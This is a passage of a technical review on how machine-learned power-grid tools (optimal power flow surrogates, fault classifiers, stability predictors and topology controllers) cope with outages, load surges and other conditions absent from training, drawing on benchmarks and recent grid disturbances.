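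Operators study only a shorter list of outages, but even that takes a lot of computation. In *PF∆*, Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) describe outage studies that need thousands of power flows about every five minutes, and note that operators use the faster DC approximation because solving the AC equations takes too long. Learned surrogates are meant to remove that delay.

### What the models take in and put out

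Each bus has four quantities (active power, reactive power, and the size and angle of the voltage), of which two are known and two are unknown. Both powers are known at a bus with only customers. At a generator bus, the operator sets the active power and the voltage size. One generator bus, the slack bus, has a fixed voltage size and angle, and its generator covers any remaining gap between supply and demand.

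The standard solver, Newton-Raphson, guesses the unknown voltages, calculates the mismatch at each bus (the power missing or left over), corrects the guess and repeats until the mismatch is negligible. A power-flow surrogate predicts the unknowns directly, so its errors show up as mismatches at the buses.

An OPF surrogate usually takes the load at every bus and returns the generators' power and voltage settings. A conventional power flow then computes the resulting line flows, which takes up much of the time. In *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a plain neural network takes 0.4 milliseconds on a 118-bus DC problem, where a matrix multiplication gives the flows, and 11 milliseconds on the AC problem, which requires Newton-Raphson.

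### Why a small error can overload a line

Consider three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. Bus 1 has a generator that costs $20 per MWh. Bus 3 has a city that uses 240 MW and a local generator that costs $50 per MWh. In the DC approximation, the flow on the line between buses *i* and *j* is

$$f_{ij} = B_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $\theta$ is the voltage angle and $B_{ij}$ measures how easily the line carries power. With identical lines, two thirds of bus 1's output takes the direct line to the city and one third goes round through bus 2. The cheapest legal answer is 150 MW from bus 1, which puts exactly 100 MW on the direct line, and 90 MW from the local generator. It costs $7,500 an hour.

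Suppose a surrogate returns settings of 153 MW and 87 MW. These are off by 2 to 3 per cent, and they put 102 MW on the direct line, which is over its limit. OPF increases cheap generation until it reaches a limit, so its solutions tend to lie exactly on one, where an error in one direction is a violation. The surrogate's settings cost $7,410, which is less than the true optimum because they break a limit. A cost below the optimum is therefore a warning sign.

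Even an exact solver's answer has this weakness when loads change after the calculation. *Robust AC Optimal Power Flow with Robust Convex Restriction* (2020) tested the cheapest settings on networks of up to 179 buses and found them very sensitive to load variations of 1 per cent. Settings that left enough room for the variation cost at most about 1 per cent more.

Total cost can also be close to optimal even when the plant settings are wrong, because too much output at one plant can offset too little at another. On a 300-bus DC problem, a linear regression in ML-OPF-Bench came within 0.003 per cent of the optimal cost but still broke network limits.

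### What an outage does to the right answer

Now the line between buses 1 and 2 trips. All of bus 1's output has to take the direct line, which can carry at most 100 MW. The cheapest dispatch within the limits becomes 100 MW from bus 1 and 140 MW from the local generator, at $9,000 an hour. Because the city's demand hasn't changed, a surrogate whose only inputs are the loads still assigns 150 MW to bus 1, which loads the direct line 50 per cent above its limit. This is concept drift, because the equations have changed.

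A security-constrained OPF would have kept bus 1 at 100 MW from the start, at an extra cost of $1,500 an hour, because losing any one of the three lines leaves a single route to the city.

Graph neural networks take the grid's layout as an input and pass information between buses along the lines in service, so a missing line changes the computation. A model trained only on the intact grid still has to extrapolate after an outage.

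### Power flow with one or two elements out

Rivera and colleagues built a dataset of 859,800 solved power flows to test surrogates under such changes, on six networks of 14 to 2,000 buses. They varied loads, generator settings and the network together. Many earlier datasets draw each load from within 20 per cent of its usual value, which they found too uniform. They instead used OPF-Learn, which starts with a region containing every load pattern the grid could serve and samples evenly from it. When the solver proves that a pattern can't be served, the proof also rules out the patterns around it, so the method removes them from the region and continues.

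They removed nothing, up to two lines, up to two generators, or one line and one generator from the network, with equal probability. To vary the generator settings, they shuffled the costs among the generators so that different plants were cheapest. In some cases, they also raised the power flow step by step until just before the equations stopped having a solution, the point that corresponds to voltage collapse on a real grid.

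They then trained three kinds of graph network, mainly on the 118-bus system. Models trained only on the intact network did poorly on single and double outages. Adding single outages to the training set improved all three on both. The variety of networks in the training set appeared to matter more than the number of cases. This is the best evidence that training can prepare a surrogate for an outage, but it concerns how well the models balance power at each bus, not whether lines stay within their limits.

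None of the models came near the accuracy of Newton-Raphson, which reduces the mismatch to about one-millionth of the system's base unit. Training on cases close to collapse improved accuracy on those cases but reduced it on ordinary ones. All three models also performed poorly when Rivera and colleagues trained them on a 118-bus grid and tested them on grids with 57 or 500 buses.

The fastest model was about five times as fast as the Newton-Raphson solver, but it ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a CPU. The solver also started each case from a flat guess, with every voltage at its nominal magnitude. An operator would normally start from the grid's present state, which makes success much more likely. From the flat guess, it solved 95.2 per cent of the 57-bus cases, 65.7 per cent of the 118-bus cases, 43.4 per cent of the 500-bus cases and none of the 2,000-bus cases. Only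 about one test case in eleven was near collapse, so most of the 118-bus failures were ordinary cases that have a solution.

A surrogate also returns voltages for every case, including those in which the equations have no solution. Newton-Raphson at least fails to converge in those cases, though the failure does not identify the cause. Rivera and colleagues note that no benchmark yet measures whether a model can recognise unsolvable cases. An operator checking double outages most needs to find these.

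### A load surge on an intact network

Liu and colleagues compare 11 learned methods for DC-OPF and 12 for AC-OPF, each trained on 10,000 solved cases. Their networks come from a library that an engineering task force assembled because small differences in network data made studies hard to compare (*The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms*, 2019). In ordinary conditions, the plain neural network's average error in generator output on 118 buses was only 0.711 per cent for DC and 0.306 per cent for AC. Linear regression ranked first overall for DC and second for AC, which suggests that a simple linear fit captures much of the task when loads stay near their usual values.

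One test raised the standard deviation of the load variation from 12 to 25 per cent without retraining the models. This made a given load exceed its average by 36 per cent or more in about one case in 13, up from about one in 740. The errors, limit violations and cost gaps together grew by a median factor of about 3 for DC and 2 for AC. The limits stayed the same, so this is covariate shift with some extrapolation, and most methods performed moderately well under it.

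The other test used the library's raised-demand version of the same network, with heavy loads and congested lines. The plain neural network's error rose from 0.711 to 78.020 per cent for DC and from 0.306 to 87.063 per cent for AC. The graph network's settings did not lead to a solvable AC power flow in any test case. Many methods appeared to beat the optimal cost by a wide margin, for the same reason as in the triangle.

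The raised-demand version changes the operating limits as well as the loads, so the test can't separate the error caused by extrapolation from the error caused by concept drift. A real surge on a hot day would raise the loads but leave most of the limits unchanged, so the 78 per cent error may overstate what an operator would see.

### Penalties in training and corrections in use

Several of the methods try to teach the limits during training. The simplest adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

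$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + w \times \text{violation of limits}$$

Other methods raise the weight *w* on any limit that the model keeps breaking, or penalise departures from the mathematical conditions that an optimal answer must satisfy. In the raised-demand test, all of them broke limits about as badly as the plain network.

The triangle shows why. A penalty during training teaches the model to keep bus 1 at or below 150 MW, the limit in the training cases. The penalty acts only during training, so if a line later trips and the limit falls to 100 MW, the trained model does not change. Even if the limit stays the same, the penalty shapes the model's answers only for loads near those it trained on.

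Two methods kept violations low, and both do their work at the moment of use. Projection, for the DC problem, takes the model's settings $\hat{P}$ and finds the nearest settings that obey every limit:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{F}} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P - \hat{P} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the feasible region, the set of all settings that satisfy the current limits and balance supply with demand. In the triangle after the outage, projection moves the answer from 150 and 90 MW to 100 and 140 MW, which happens to be the optimum. If the surrogate had output 60 and 180 MW, which is feasible but expensive, projection would have left it unchanged because it does not take cost into account.

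Feasibility recovery for the AC problem runs a power flow on the model's settings and calls a conventional OPF solver if any limit is broken. The table gives the time per case in milliseconds under ordinary conditions.

| | 30 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, prediction alone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DC, with projection | 1.0 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| AC, prediction and power flow | 9.7 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
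| AC, with feasibility recovery | 233 | 564 | 1,553 |

The AC model's settings failed the check in every test case, even in ordinary conditions, so the conventional solver ran every time and the learned prediction saved little or nothing. On the 300-bus grid, the solver also found no solution in 108 of 1,000 cases, although a different solver had solved all of them to create the data.

Liu and colleagues point out that both corrections received the new limits, so their success is not evidence that the underlying models generalise. The projection also solves an optimisation problem over the same limits as the DC-OPF it is meant to replace. When a surrogate needs this much correction, the case for it depends on whether prediction plus correction is faster than solving the DC-OPF directly, and ML-OPF-Bench does not rank a plain conventional solver.

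### Networks the model has never seen

Penalties do better in *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on entire power networks that were absent from training. For example, a model trained on the 30- and 57-bus networks must produce settings for the 118-bus network. The violation score is the sum of power mismatches and line overloads, adjusted for network size. For the best type of graph neural network, a loss with penalties cut this score on unseen networks by a factor of 3 to 82 compared with ordinary training.

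The results probably differ from those of ML-OPF-Bench because the models receive different inputs. Jin and colleagues' models take each line's electrical properties and limit as inputs, so a penalty can train them to respect whatever limit they are given. Most of Liu and colleagues' models take only loads. The scores also measure different things. Liu and colleagues run a power flow before scoring, which removes the mismatches, while Jin and colleagues' score includes mismatches, which the penalties act on directly.

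Although the penalties reduced violations, they left the distance between the model's settings and the true optimum practically unchanged on both unseen networks when the model had trained only on the 30-bus network.

Accuracy also fell as grids got larger. On grids it had trained on, a transformer, a neural network that lets every bus exchange information with every other, had a violation score of 0.06 with 30 buses, 0.69 with 118 and 15.4 with 500. Errors were generally larger when the total load was higher, although models that treat generators, loads and buses as different kinds of object lost much less accuracy at high loads not seen in training. Errors also tended to concentrate at buses with many connections, where a mistake affects the most lines.

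On a 500-bus network, a model pretrained on small networks needed 84 per cent fewer training steps than a new model to reach the same violation level. That helps a company adopting a surrogate for a new grid, but not an operator in the minutes after a line trips, when there is no time for even a short round of training.

### Building the solver into the model

Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, avoid retraining by making each layer of the network one step of a conventional optimisation method, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. It attaches a price to every line limit and updates the price at each step:

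$$\nu_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \nu + \sigma\,(f - \bar{f})\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the flow, $\bar{f}$ the limit and $\sigma$ a step size. While a line is over its limit its price rises, and the generators that load the line reduce their output in response. In the triangle after the outage, the price on the direct line climbs to $30 per MWh, the gap between the two generators' costs, and bus 1 settles at 100 MW.

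Training adjusts only the step sizes, through two numbers per network. The lines in service, the limits and the loads enter as data at every step. If the steps converge, the result is the true optimum of the DC problem for the current network, whatever the learned numbers are. For the AC problem, the method may reach an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

Chehade and Zhu tested four networks of 300 to 9,241 buses, with outages of single lines and generators that were absent from training. They compared Loop-OPF with two learned models that receive the changed network as input. The table shows the percentage by which the worst line in each case exceeded its limit, averaged over cases with and without outages.

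| Buses | Dense network | Graph network | Loop-OPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.9 | 6.2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,354 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 2,869 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9,241 | 2.5 | 17.6 | 0.35 |

The 2,869-bus network has little congestion, so almost any method does well there. A separate test on 300 buses required one set of generator settings that would stay secure after the loss of any of 32 heavily loaded lines. Loop-OPF's settings were secure in every test case, while those of two competing learned methods were secure in 1.4 and 15.7 per cent of cases. A repair step made the competitors' settings secure, but they then cost at least 0.39 per cent more than the optimum.

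Training mainly made the method faster. With its initial step sizes, it reached similar accuracy on the three congested networks after about twice as many steps. The method therefore withstands outages because it solves the actual problem for the actual network, as projection does. This takes longer than a single prediction. On the three smaller networks each step takes 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds, so 600 steps take about a second and the longest runs, of 8,192 steps, take 13 to 16 seconds. Chehade and Zhu do not report how long the conventional solver took to produce their reference answers. That comparison matters because such solvers handle DC-OPF well.

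In *AC-Network-Informed DC Optimal Power Flow for Electricity Markets* (Constante, Quisaguano and colleagues, 2024), a neural network predicts a multiplier for the demand at each bus to make up for what the DC approximation leaves out, such as the power lost in the lines. A conventional solver then solves the DC-OPF with the adjusted demands.

The study tested every outage of a single line that does not split the network, and none of these outages appeared in training. On the intact 30-, 57- and 118-bus networks, the error in total cost was below 0.65, 0.71 and 1.38 per cent in 98 per cent of cases. After an outage, these limits rose to 3.60, 3.17 and 1.65 per cent. Some loss of accuracy is expected because the multipliers come from the intact network, and the loss was smallest on the 118-bus network. These errors are in cost only, and a line can be overloaded even when the cost is almost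 right.

### Feeding the solved power flow back

*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* adds the step that most surrogates lack, which revises the settings when the solved power flow breaks a limit. The method runs the power flow, measures the excess $r_j$ over each limit *j*, and combines them into one score:

$$\psi = \sqrt{\sum_j \max(0, r_j)^2}$$

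It then calculates how much each generator setting affects the score and changes the settings by the amount that would bring the score to zero if the effects were linear. In the triangle after the outage, the excess is 50 MW and each megawatt cut at bus 1 reduces it by one megawatt, so a single step cuts bus 1 from 150 to 100 MW. AC flows are not linear, so the method repeats the power flow calculation and the correction up to 40 times.

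The test used a 14-bus network and three learned methods trained only on loads within 10 per cent of normal. DeepOPF predicts some of the settings and calculates the rest from the equations. PINN includes the physics in its training loss. FSNet searches for allowable settings each time it is used. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the settings obeyed every limit before correction.

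| Condition | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Extreme weather | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Light load | 0 | 0 | 94.6 |
| Load moved to other places | 50.9 | 7.5 | 99.5 |
| Heavy load | 79.2 | 0 | 99.9 |

With the correction, all three methods reached 100 per cent in every condition. The average time per case for DeepOPF and PINN rose from about 30 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 for a conventional solver. FSNet hardly needed the correction. This fits the pattern in ML-OPF-Bench, where methods that check limits during use still work after the shift, and physics in the training loss did not protect PINN. Light load did as much harm as extreme weather, so surges are not the only danger.

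The four unusual conditions come from STORM-OPF, a benchmark that Afrin and Ardakanian published in 2026. They found that methods that perform well under ordinary conditions can fail badly under stress, and that adding stressed cases to the training set did not consistently fix this. Rivera and colleagues did see gains from training on outages, but for a power-flow surrogate, where even a slightly smaller mismatch is an improvement. OPF settings still count as a failure if they exceed one limit by a little.

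The correction does not take cost into account as it searches, and it may not find legal settings within 40 attempts. When it does find them, they cost 1 to 10 per cent more on average than the best settings from five solver runs, while the settings from a single solver run cost 13 per cent more.

### What the tests leave out

These tests mostly treat high demand and line outages separately, although a winter storm can bring both at once. Liu and colleagues raise the loads on an intact network and leave outages to future work. The 14-bus test also keeps every line in service. Rivera and colleagues combine unusual loads with outages, but they evaluate the power balance and not overloads. Their outages are random and involve at most two elements, whereas ice or wind can take out several neighbouring lines. Chehade and Zhu's test set has seven line outages and seven generator outages per network,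 on grids with hundreds or thousands of lines. Only a worst-case proof could rule out a bad result on an untested outage, even if the average over those 14 is low.

The networks are standard test cases, and some are synthetic. The 14-bus system approximates part of the American grid as it was in February 1962. Jin and colleagues say they had to use synthetic data because they lacked data from real grids, and synthetic data may miss conditions that occur in practice. Loads drawn at random also lack real patterns, such as houses across a region turning up their heating at the same time on a cold evening.

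The speed comparisons are biased towards the surrogates. Newton-Raphson had to start from a flat guess on an ordinary processor, while the surrogates ran on graphics processors. The 220 milliseconds for the 14-bus solver was measured with Pandapower, a Python package, on one of the smallest networks in use. Jin and colleagues cite several conventional solvers that now run on graphics processors. A fair test would start a fast solver from the last known state of the grid, run it on the same hardware as the surrogate, and compare how long each takes to reach settings that pass a full AC check.

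## Can learned detectors recognise disturbances they were not trained on?

After a short circuit, protection relays have to disconnect the faulty equipment within a fraction of a second, and the operator needs to know whether the rest of the grid will stay stable. Researchers have built learned detectors for both purposes. A fault classifier identifies the type of fault from voltage and current measurements. A stability predictor takes the state of the grid and a disturbance, often one that has not happened yet, and returns "stable" or "unstable". Both learn mostly from simulations.

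### Classifying a fault

Conventional relays don't identify the type of fault. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) describes how an overcurrent relay trips when the current passes a threshold, and how a distance relay locates the fault from the measured impedance, the ratio of voltage to current. Identifying the type means working out which of a line's three wires, or phases, the fault involves. The usual short circuits connect one wire to the ground, two wires to each other, or all three together, and each type disturbs the three voltages differently.

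Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, identify the type from voltages at a few points on a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to customers. They compare each voltage just before the fault with the same voltage during it. When the fault has a high resistance $R$, the relative drop at a sensor is roughly

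$$d \approx \frac{\kappa}{R}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the network between the fault and the sensor. If a 10-ohm fault lowers the voltage by 5 per cent, a 100-ohm fault lowers it by about 0.5 per cent. A sensor that only just meets the usual accuracy standard adds noise of about 0.47 per cent to the comparison, so the second fault is almost invisible. Phung and colleagues found that three such sensors classify 90 to 96 per cent of simulated faults correctly, and that more precise sensors raise this to between 96 and 99 per cent. Thirteen types of classifier made much less difference than the sensors did.

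### Predicting stability

The rotors of a grid's conventional generators have to turn in step. A rotor's angle $\delta$ relative to the others follows

$$M\,\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2} = P_m - P_{max}\sin\delta$$

Here $P_m$ is the power the turbine supplies, $P_{max}$ is the most the network can carry away from the plant, and $M$ measures the rotor's inertia. During a short circuit close to the plant, almost no power gets out, so the rotor speeds up. Once relays clear the fault, the network slows the rotor again, unless the angle has already gone too far. The largest angle from which the rotor can recover, $\delta_c$, comes from setting the energy it gains during the fault equal to the energy the network can take back afterwards:

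$$\cos\delta_c = \frac{P_m}{P_{max}}(\delta_{max}-\delta_0)+\cos\delta_{max}, \qquad t_c = \sqrt{\frac{2M(\delta_c-\delta_0)}{P_m}}$$

The starting angle is $\delta_0$, the largest angle from which the plant can recover is $\delta_{max} = 180° - \delta_0$, and $t_c$ is the duration of the longest fault the plant can withstand.

A plant running at full power on a 50 Hz grid, with a typical inertia constant of 5 seconds and a network that can carry twice its power, stays stable through faults of up to 0.23 seconds. With a line out for maintenance, the network can carry only 1.5 times the plant's power, and the limit falls to 0.17 seconds. A 0.2-second fault therefore causes instability only during the maintenance. A predictor trained on the intact network, with no input for the missing line, returns "stable" in both cases. This is concept drift, and it causes the predictor to miss an unstable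 case.

### Where the labels come from

A network with many generators has no such formula, so modellers simulate each disturbance and label the result. *Transient Stability Assessment via LLM-Driven Simulation and Neural Architecture Search*, by Hu, Wang and Pal, simulates short circuits, line outages and generator trips on a standard 39-bus network. It labels a case stable if, for five seconds after the disturbance, all rotors stay less than 180 degrees apart and all voltages and the frequency stay within set bands.

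Unstable cases are rare in simulations of ordinary conditions, because operators run the grid so that it can survive a single failure. In the data behind *Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients* (2026), nearly all the unstable outcomes came from a small group of heavily loaded cases, clustered on a few lines. Modellers usually compensate by deliberately sampling severe cases. In Hu, Wang and Pal's dataset, 49 per cent of cases are unstable, a far higher share than an operator would see.

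The difference matters when reading test scores. Suppose a predictor catches 97.5 per cent of unstable cases and raises an alarm on 5 per cent of stable ones. The table compares 10,000 checks in a balanced test with 10,000 in service, where 40 cases are unstable.

| | Unstable | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 5,000 | 4,875 | 125 | 250 | 95% |
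| In service | 40 | 39 | 1 | 498 | 7% |

A program that always returned "stable" would be 99.6 per cent accurate in service but would miss all 40 unstable cases. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure, and missed cases need to be counted separately.

The two errors also differ in cost. A false alarm may cost one extra simulation, while a miss can contribute to a blackout. If $p$ is the predicted probability of instability, the cheapest rule is to raise an alarm when

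$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false}+C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is about 0.1 per cent. Cremer and Strbac's *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) applies this principle in a workflow where a classifier ranks possible failures by risk and operators run conventional assessments only on the risky ones. In case studies this cut the number of conventional assessments by up to 95 per cent at the same tolerance for risk, although Cremer and Strbac left tests of dynamic stability to future work. The conventional assessments can correct false alarms, but not an unstable case that the classifier ranks as safe, because nobody simulates it.

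### Fault classifiers under changed conditions

Phung and colleagues trained classifiers on three standard feeders, each with three sensors, and then changed one condition at a time. The table shows the percentage of faults classified correctly.

| Change after training | 13-node feeder | 34-node feeder | 123-node feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 |
| Load goes from low to high | 89.7 | 95.3 | 87.2 |
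| Sensors noisier than in training | 88.0 | 95.8 | 86.2 |
| One of three sensors fails | 86.3 | 93.5 | 81.7 |
| Two of three sensors fail | 70.7 | 80.0 | 67.7 |

Higher load reduced performance only slightly, while losing sensors reduced it far more. In a separate comparison in the same paper, however, one failed sensor lowered performance by at most 0.6 points, perhaps because the classifier could retrain on the other two.

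The generation mix matters because the software in solar and battery inverters limits the current they feed into a fault. Phung and colleagues also used a public set of 12,600 simulated faults on a 240-bus network, with six levels of local generation. A classifier trained on all six levels reached 91.3 per cent accuracy when its inputs measured how unbalanced the three phases were. When they trained it only on cases without local generation and tested it on the other five levels, it reached 89 to 90 per cent. With cruder inputs that pool the three phases, the same change in training lowered accuracy from 87.3 per cent to between 81 and 84 per cent, so much of the robustness came from the choice of inputs.

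Performance can fall much further when the test conditions change completely. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) tested fault detectors on simulated voltage and current waves from four grids between 20 and 345 kilovolts. Its main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faults a model detects and the share of healthy moments it recognises as healthy. A model that always returns "fault" scores 0.5.

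On data like the training data, the detectors scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Oelhaf and colleagues then changed both the operating conditions and the range of faults on the same grids. Neural networks that read the raw waves generally kept high scores, some about 0.99. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had scored best on the validation data in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but its score fell to about 0.5 in several of them. In those cases it called nearly everything a fault, including almost every healthy moment. On one grid a simple current threshold scored 0.916, while the selected random forest scored 0.499.

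These false-alarm figures probably understate the problem. The healthy moments all come from just before or after a fault, so the test does not show whether a detector would trip a line during harmless switching, which can also cause a surge of current. On two of the grids, the detectors missed 19 to 26 per cent of the time windows that contained a fault, even without any shift. Some of these misses are delays of a few milliseconds, because a 50-millisecond window counts as faulty if the fault touches any part of it.

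### Moving a detector to another grid

Oelhaf and colleagues also trained neural networks on randomly generated grids and applied them to the four test grids without further training. Balanced accuracy for detection was about 0.87 to 0.98, except when the training and test grids differed greatly in voltage level. When detectors trained at 345 kilovolts had measurements from only one end of the line, their balanced accuracy fell to about 0.5 on every lower-voltage grid.

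Identifying the type of fault was harder. Models trained at 345 kilovolts scored 0.27 to 0.36 on the lower-voltage grids, where guessing would give 0.11 to 0.14. Further training on data from the new grid raised the scores to between 0.66 and 0.83. The ability to locate faults barely transferred. With measurements from one end of the line, the typical error was 27 to 34 per cent of the line's length, about what a model would get by always guessing the average position.

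Pretraining on other grids brought little lasting advantage. Of 72 comparisons between pretrained models and models trained only on the new grid, 66 showed no clear difference, four favoured pretraining and two favoured training from scratch. All these models had the new grid's full training set, so the experiment does not show how few local cases would be enough. Pretraining may help most when local data are scarce.

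### Stability predictors on new topologies

Much of the early work on this problem comes from Cremer, Strbac and their colleagues. *Machine-learned security assessment for changing system topologies* (Bellizio, Cremer and Strbac, 2022) describes classifiers that are accurate on one topology but often fail on another, because the new power flows can change how the system responds to the same fault. Maintenance and control actions often change the topology. *Verifying Machine Learning conclusions for securing Low Inertia systems* (Bellizio, Bugaje and colleagues) points out that decades of research on the best data, inputs and models used grids with many heavy rotating machines. Grids dominated by renewables react faster, so those choices may no longer be the best.

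Later studies measure the drop in accuracy directly. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) trained models to predict how generators move after the grid loses one element, then tested them on the loss of two and three. The mean squared errors of two recurrent neural networks rose about 13-fold and 30-fold, so their typical errors were 3.6 and 5.5 times as large. The study's own model, a transformer pretrained on other data, was hardly affected, and its error on unstable cases rose by less than 0.01. These errors in predicted movement don't convert directly into missed cases, because a poor prediction can still give the right stable or unstable label.

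*LLaTSA* (2026) also held out triple failures and a 40 per cent share of renewables from training, and reports better extrapolation than competing methods, though only on standard test networks.

Even without a new topology, a classifier can have similar accuracy on two grids but miss many more unstable cases on one of them. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) trained a stability classifier on two grids and tested it on new operating conditions of the same grids. Median accuracy was 92.9 per cent on the first grid and 91.5 per cent on the second, but the classifier missed 2.5 per cent of the unstable cases on the first and 10.5 per cent on the second.

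*Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients* compares a random split of its data, where stressed cases appear in both training and testing, with a split that leaves every stressed case out of training. The second split's test set contains 41 stressed cases, 31 of them unstable. The mix of cases in the test set changed the average error more than any choice of model in the study, so a published average error is hard to interpret without the share of stressed cases in the test set.

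### How many new cases does retraining take?

The simplest way to handle a new topology is to simulate it and retrain. The number of simulations needed depends mostly on how rare unstable cases are. *Learning to Test* (2026) trained on 5,000 cases, of which 250 were unstable. Collecting 250 unstable cases on a new topology would take about 5,000 simulations if 5 per cent of random disturbances cause instability, and about 25,000 if 1 per cent do.

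Hu, Wang and Pal generated 9,139 labelled cases on the 39-bus network in about 15 minutes, so 5,000 would take about eight minutes. Real networks have thousands of buses and take much longer to simulate, and the topology may change again before the new model is ready. *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) therefore compares each new topology with those already in the training data and retrains only if the difference is large enough. Another approach, meta-learning, trains a model on many topologies so that it can adapt to the next one using a small batch of recent simulations.

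Phung and colleagues tried a different kind of protection, letting the classifier abstain when its confidence was low. Passing the least certain 13 to 16 per cent of cases to a slower method raised accuracy on the rest to 99 per cent on two feeders, and passing on 4 per cent was enough on the third. However, the test faults resembled the training faults, and a model can be wrong with high confidence about kinds of fault missing from its training data.

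### What the simulator leaves out

The tests above all compare a model's output with a simulated answer. Suppose the simulator keeps every solar plant connected through a short circuit when some real plants would shut down. The simulator labels the case "stable", the model learns that label, and tests on other simulated cases count it as correct. Retraining on more cases from the same simulator would not correct the error.

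Simulators also leave gaps in the training data. Hu, Wang and Pal discarded cases that their simulator could not solve. It solved 285 of 300 cases when renewables supplied 10 per cent of the power, but only 212 when they supplied 50 per cent. The training data therefore contain fewer examples of high renewable supply, which is becoming more common, and the missing cases may well include some of the hardest.

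Several recent disturbances involved equipment that system studies had modelled poorly. A detector trained on those studies would have had the same omissions, although machine learning did not cause any of these disturbances.

In May 2021 and in 2022, solar plants around Odessa in west Texas cut their output after a short circuit on the grid. ERCOT (2022) puts the lost solar output at 1,112 megawatts (MW) in 2021 and 1,709 MW in 2022, not counting plants that recovered within a second. After the first event, NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) called for validation of the system models. *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reports that the standard simulation model of every plant affected in the second event failed to reproduce how the plant behaved. Nine of the 14 sites that lost output in 2022 had also lost output in 2021. Correcting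 the simulator for those nine would have helped, but the other five had been offline, under commissioning or unaffected in the first event.

On the morning of the 28 April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, all the operators' calculations found the system N-1 secure, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. At 12:32 generators began to disconnect because the voltage was too high. More than 700 MW of solar capacity tripped in a single event near Badajoz, and nearly 1,000 MW more followed in five provinces within two seconds. The disconnections pushed the voltage higher, which tripped more plants, and by 12:33:29 the whole peninsula had lost power. An N-1 calculation removes one element at a time, so it does not reproduce a cascade like this.

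The final report of a 49-member expert panel, published by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. Small solar systems also contributed, and manufacturers' data showed that many of the systems' inverters tripped on high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that such systems are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits. A simulator that represents only the transmission grid would show no reason for them to trip.

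Large data centres create the opposite problem when they disconnect, because they remove demand. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia led data centres to switch about 1,500 MW to their own backup power. Operators had not anticipated this, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a NERC review. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 connection points, fed from 25 to 30 substations, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each. The grid then had too much generation, and the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz.

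A similar loss followed on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, data centres in the same area dropped about 3,800 MW after another line fault, the largest such event that PJM has seen, according to Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW. PJM reports that the relays cleared the fault normally, so a conventional study of it would have shown the line out of service and demand unchanged.

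NERC's 2025 *State of Reliability* says that current models do not accurately represent these loads. This is partly because their behaviour depends on the customer's control settings. Bauer describes a "3 strikes you're out" logic, in which equipment counts voltage dips and disconnects at the third. A training set with one short circuit per case contains no third dip, so even a model that reproduces the simulator perfectly would predict that the data centres stay connected.

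## How do learned controllers cope when lines trip?

After a line trips, an operator or a program may have only minutes to reroute the power before neighbouring lines disconnect too. Much of the research on learned controllers for this job grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants write a program that runs a simulated grid for days or weeks. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE.

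### The control task

Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the output of every generator, the size of every load, the flow on every line, the current topology and the dates of planned maintenance. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, count 1,429 such numbers on the 36-substation grid used in several contests, a grid about a third of the size of a standard 118-bus network. The most important are the line loadings, each line's current divided by its thermal limit. A loading above 1 is an overload.

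van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, list four kinds of action. A controller can switch a line on or off, move lines, loads and generators between the two busbars of a substation, change the output of generators, or use batteries where the grid has them. Most entrants rely on switching because it costs almost nothing, whereas changing a generator's output means paying its owner.

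Moving equipment between busbars can relieve an overloaded line without changing any generator's output. Suppose two 100 MW power stations feed one substation, and two lines with limits of 120 MW run from it to the same city. If one line has half the impedance of the other, it carries two thirds of the power, 133 MW, and overloads. If each busbar instead has one power station and one line, each line carries 100 MW. But this layout is more fragile, because if a line trips, the power station on its busbar can no longer deliver power. With everything on one busbar, the same trip would push 200 MW onto the other line, but the controller would still have a few minutes to reduce generation.

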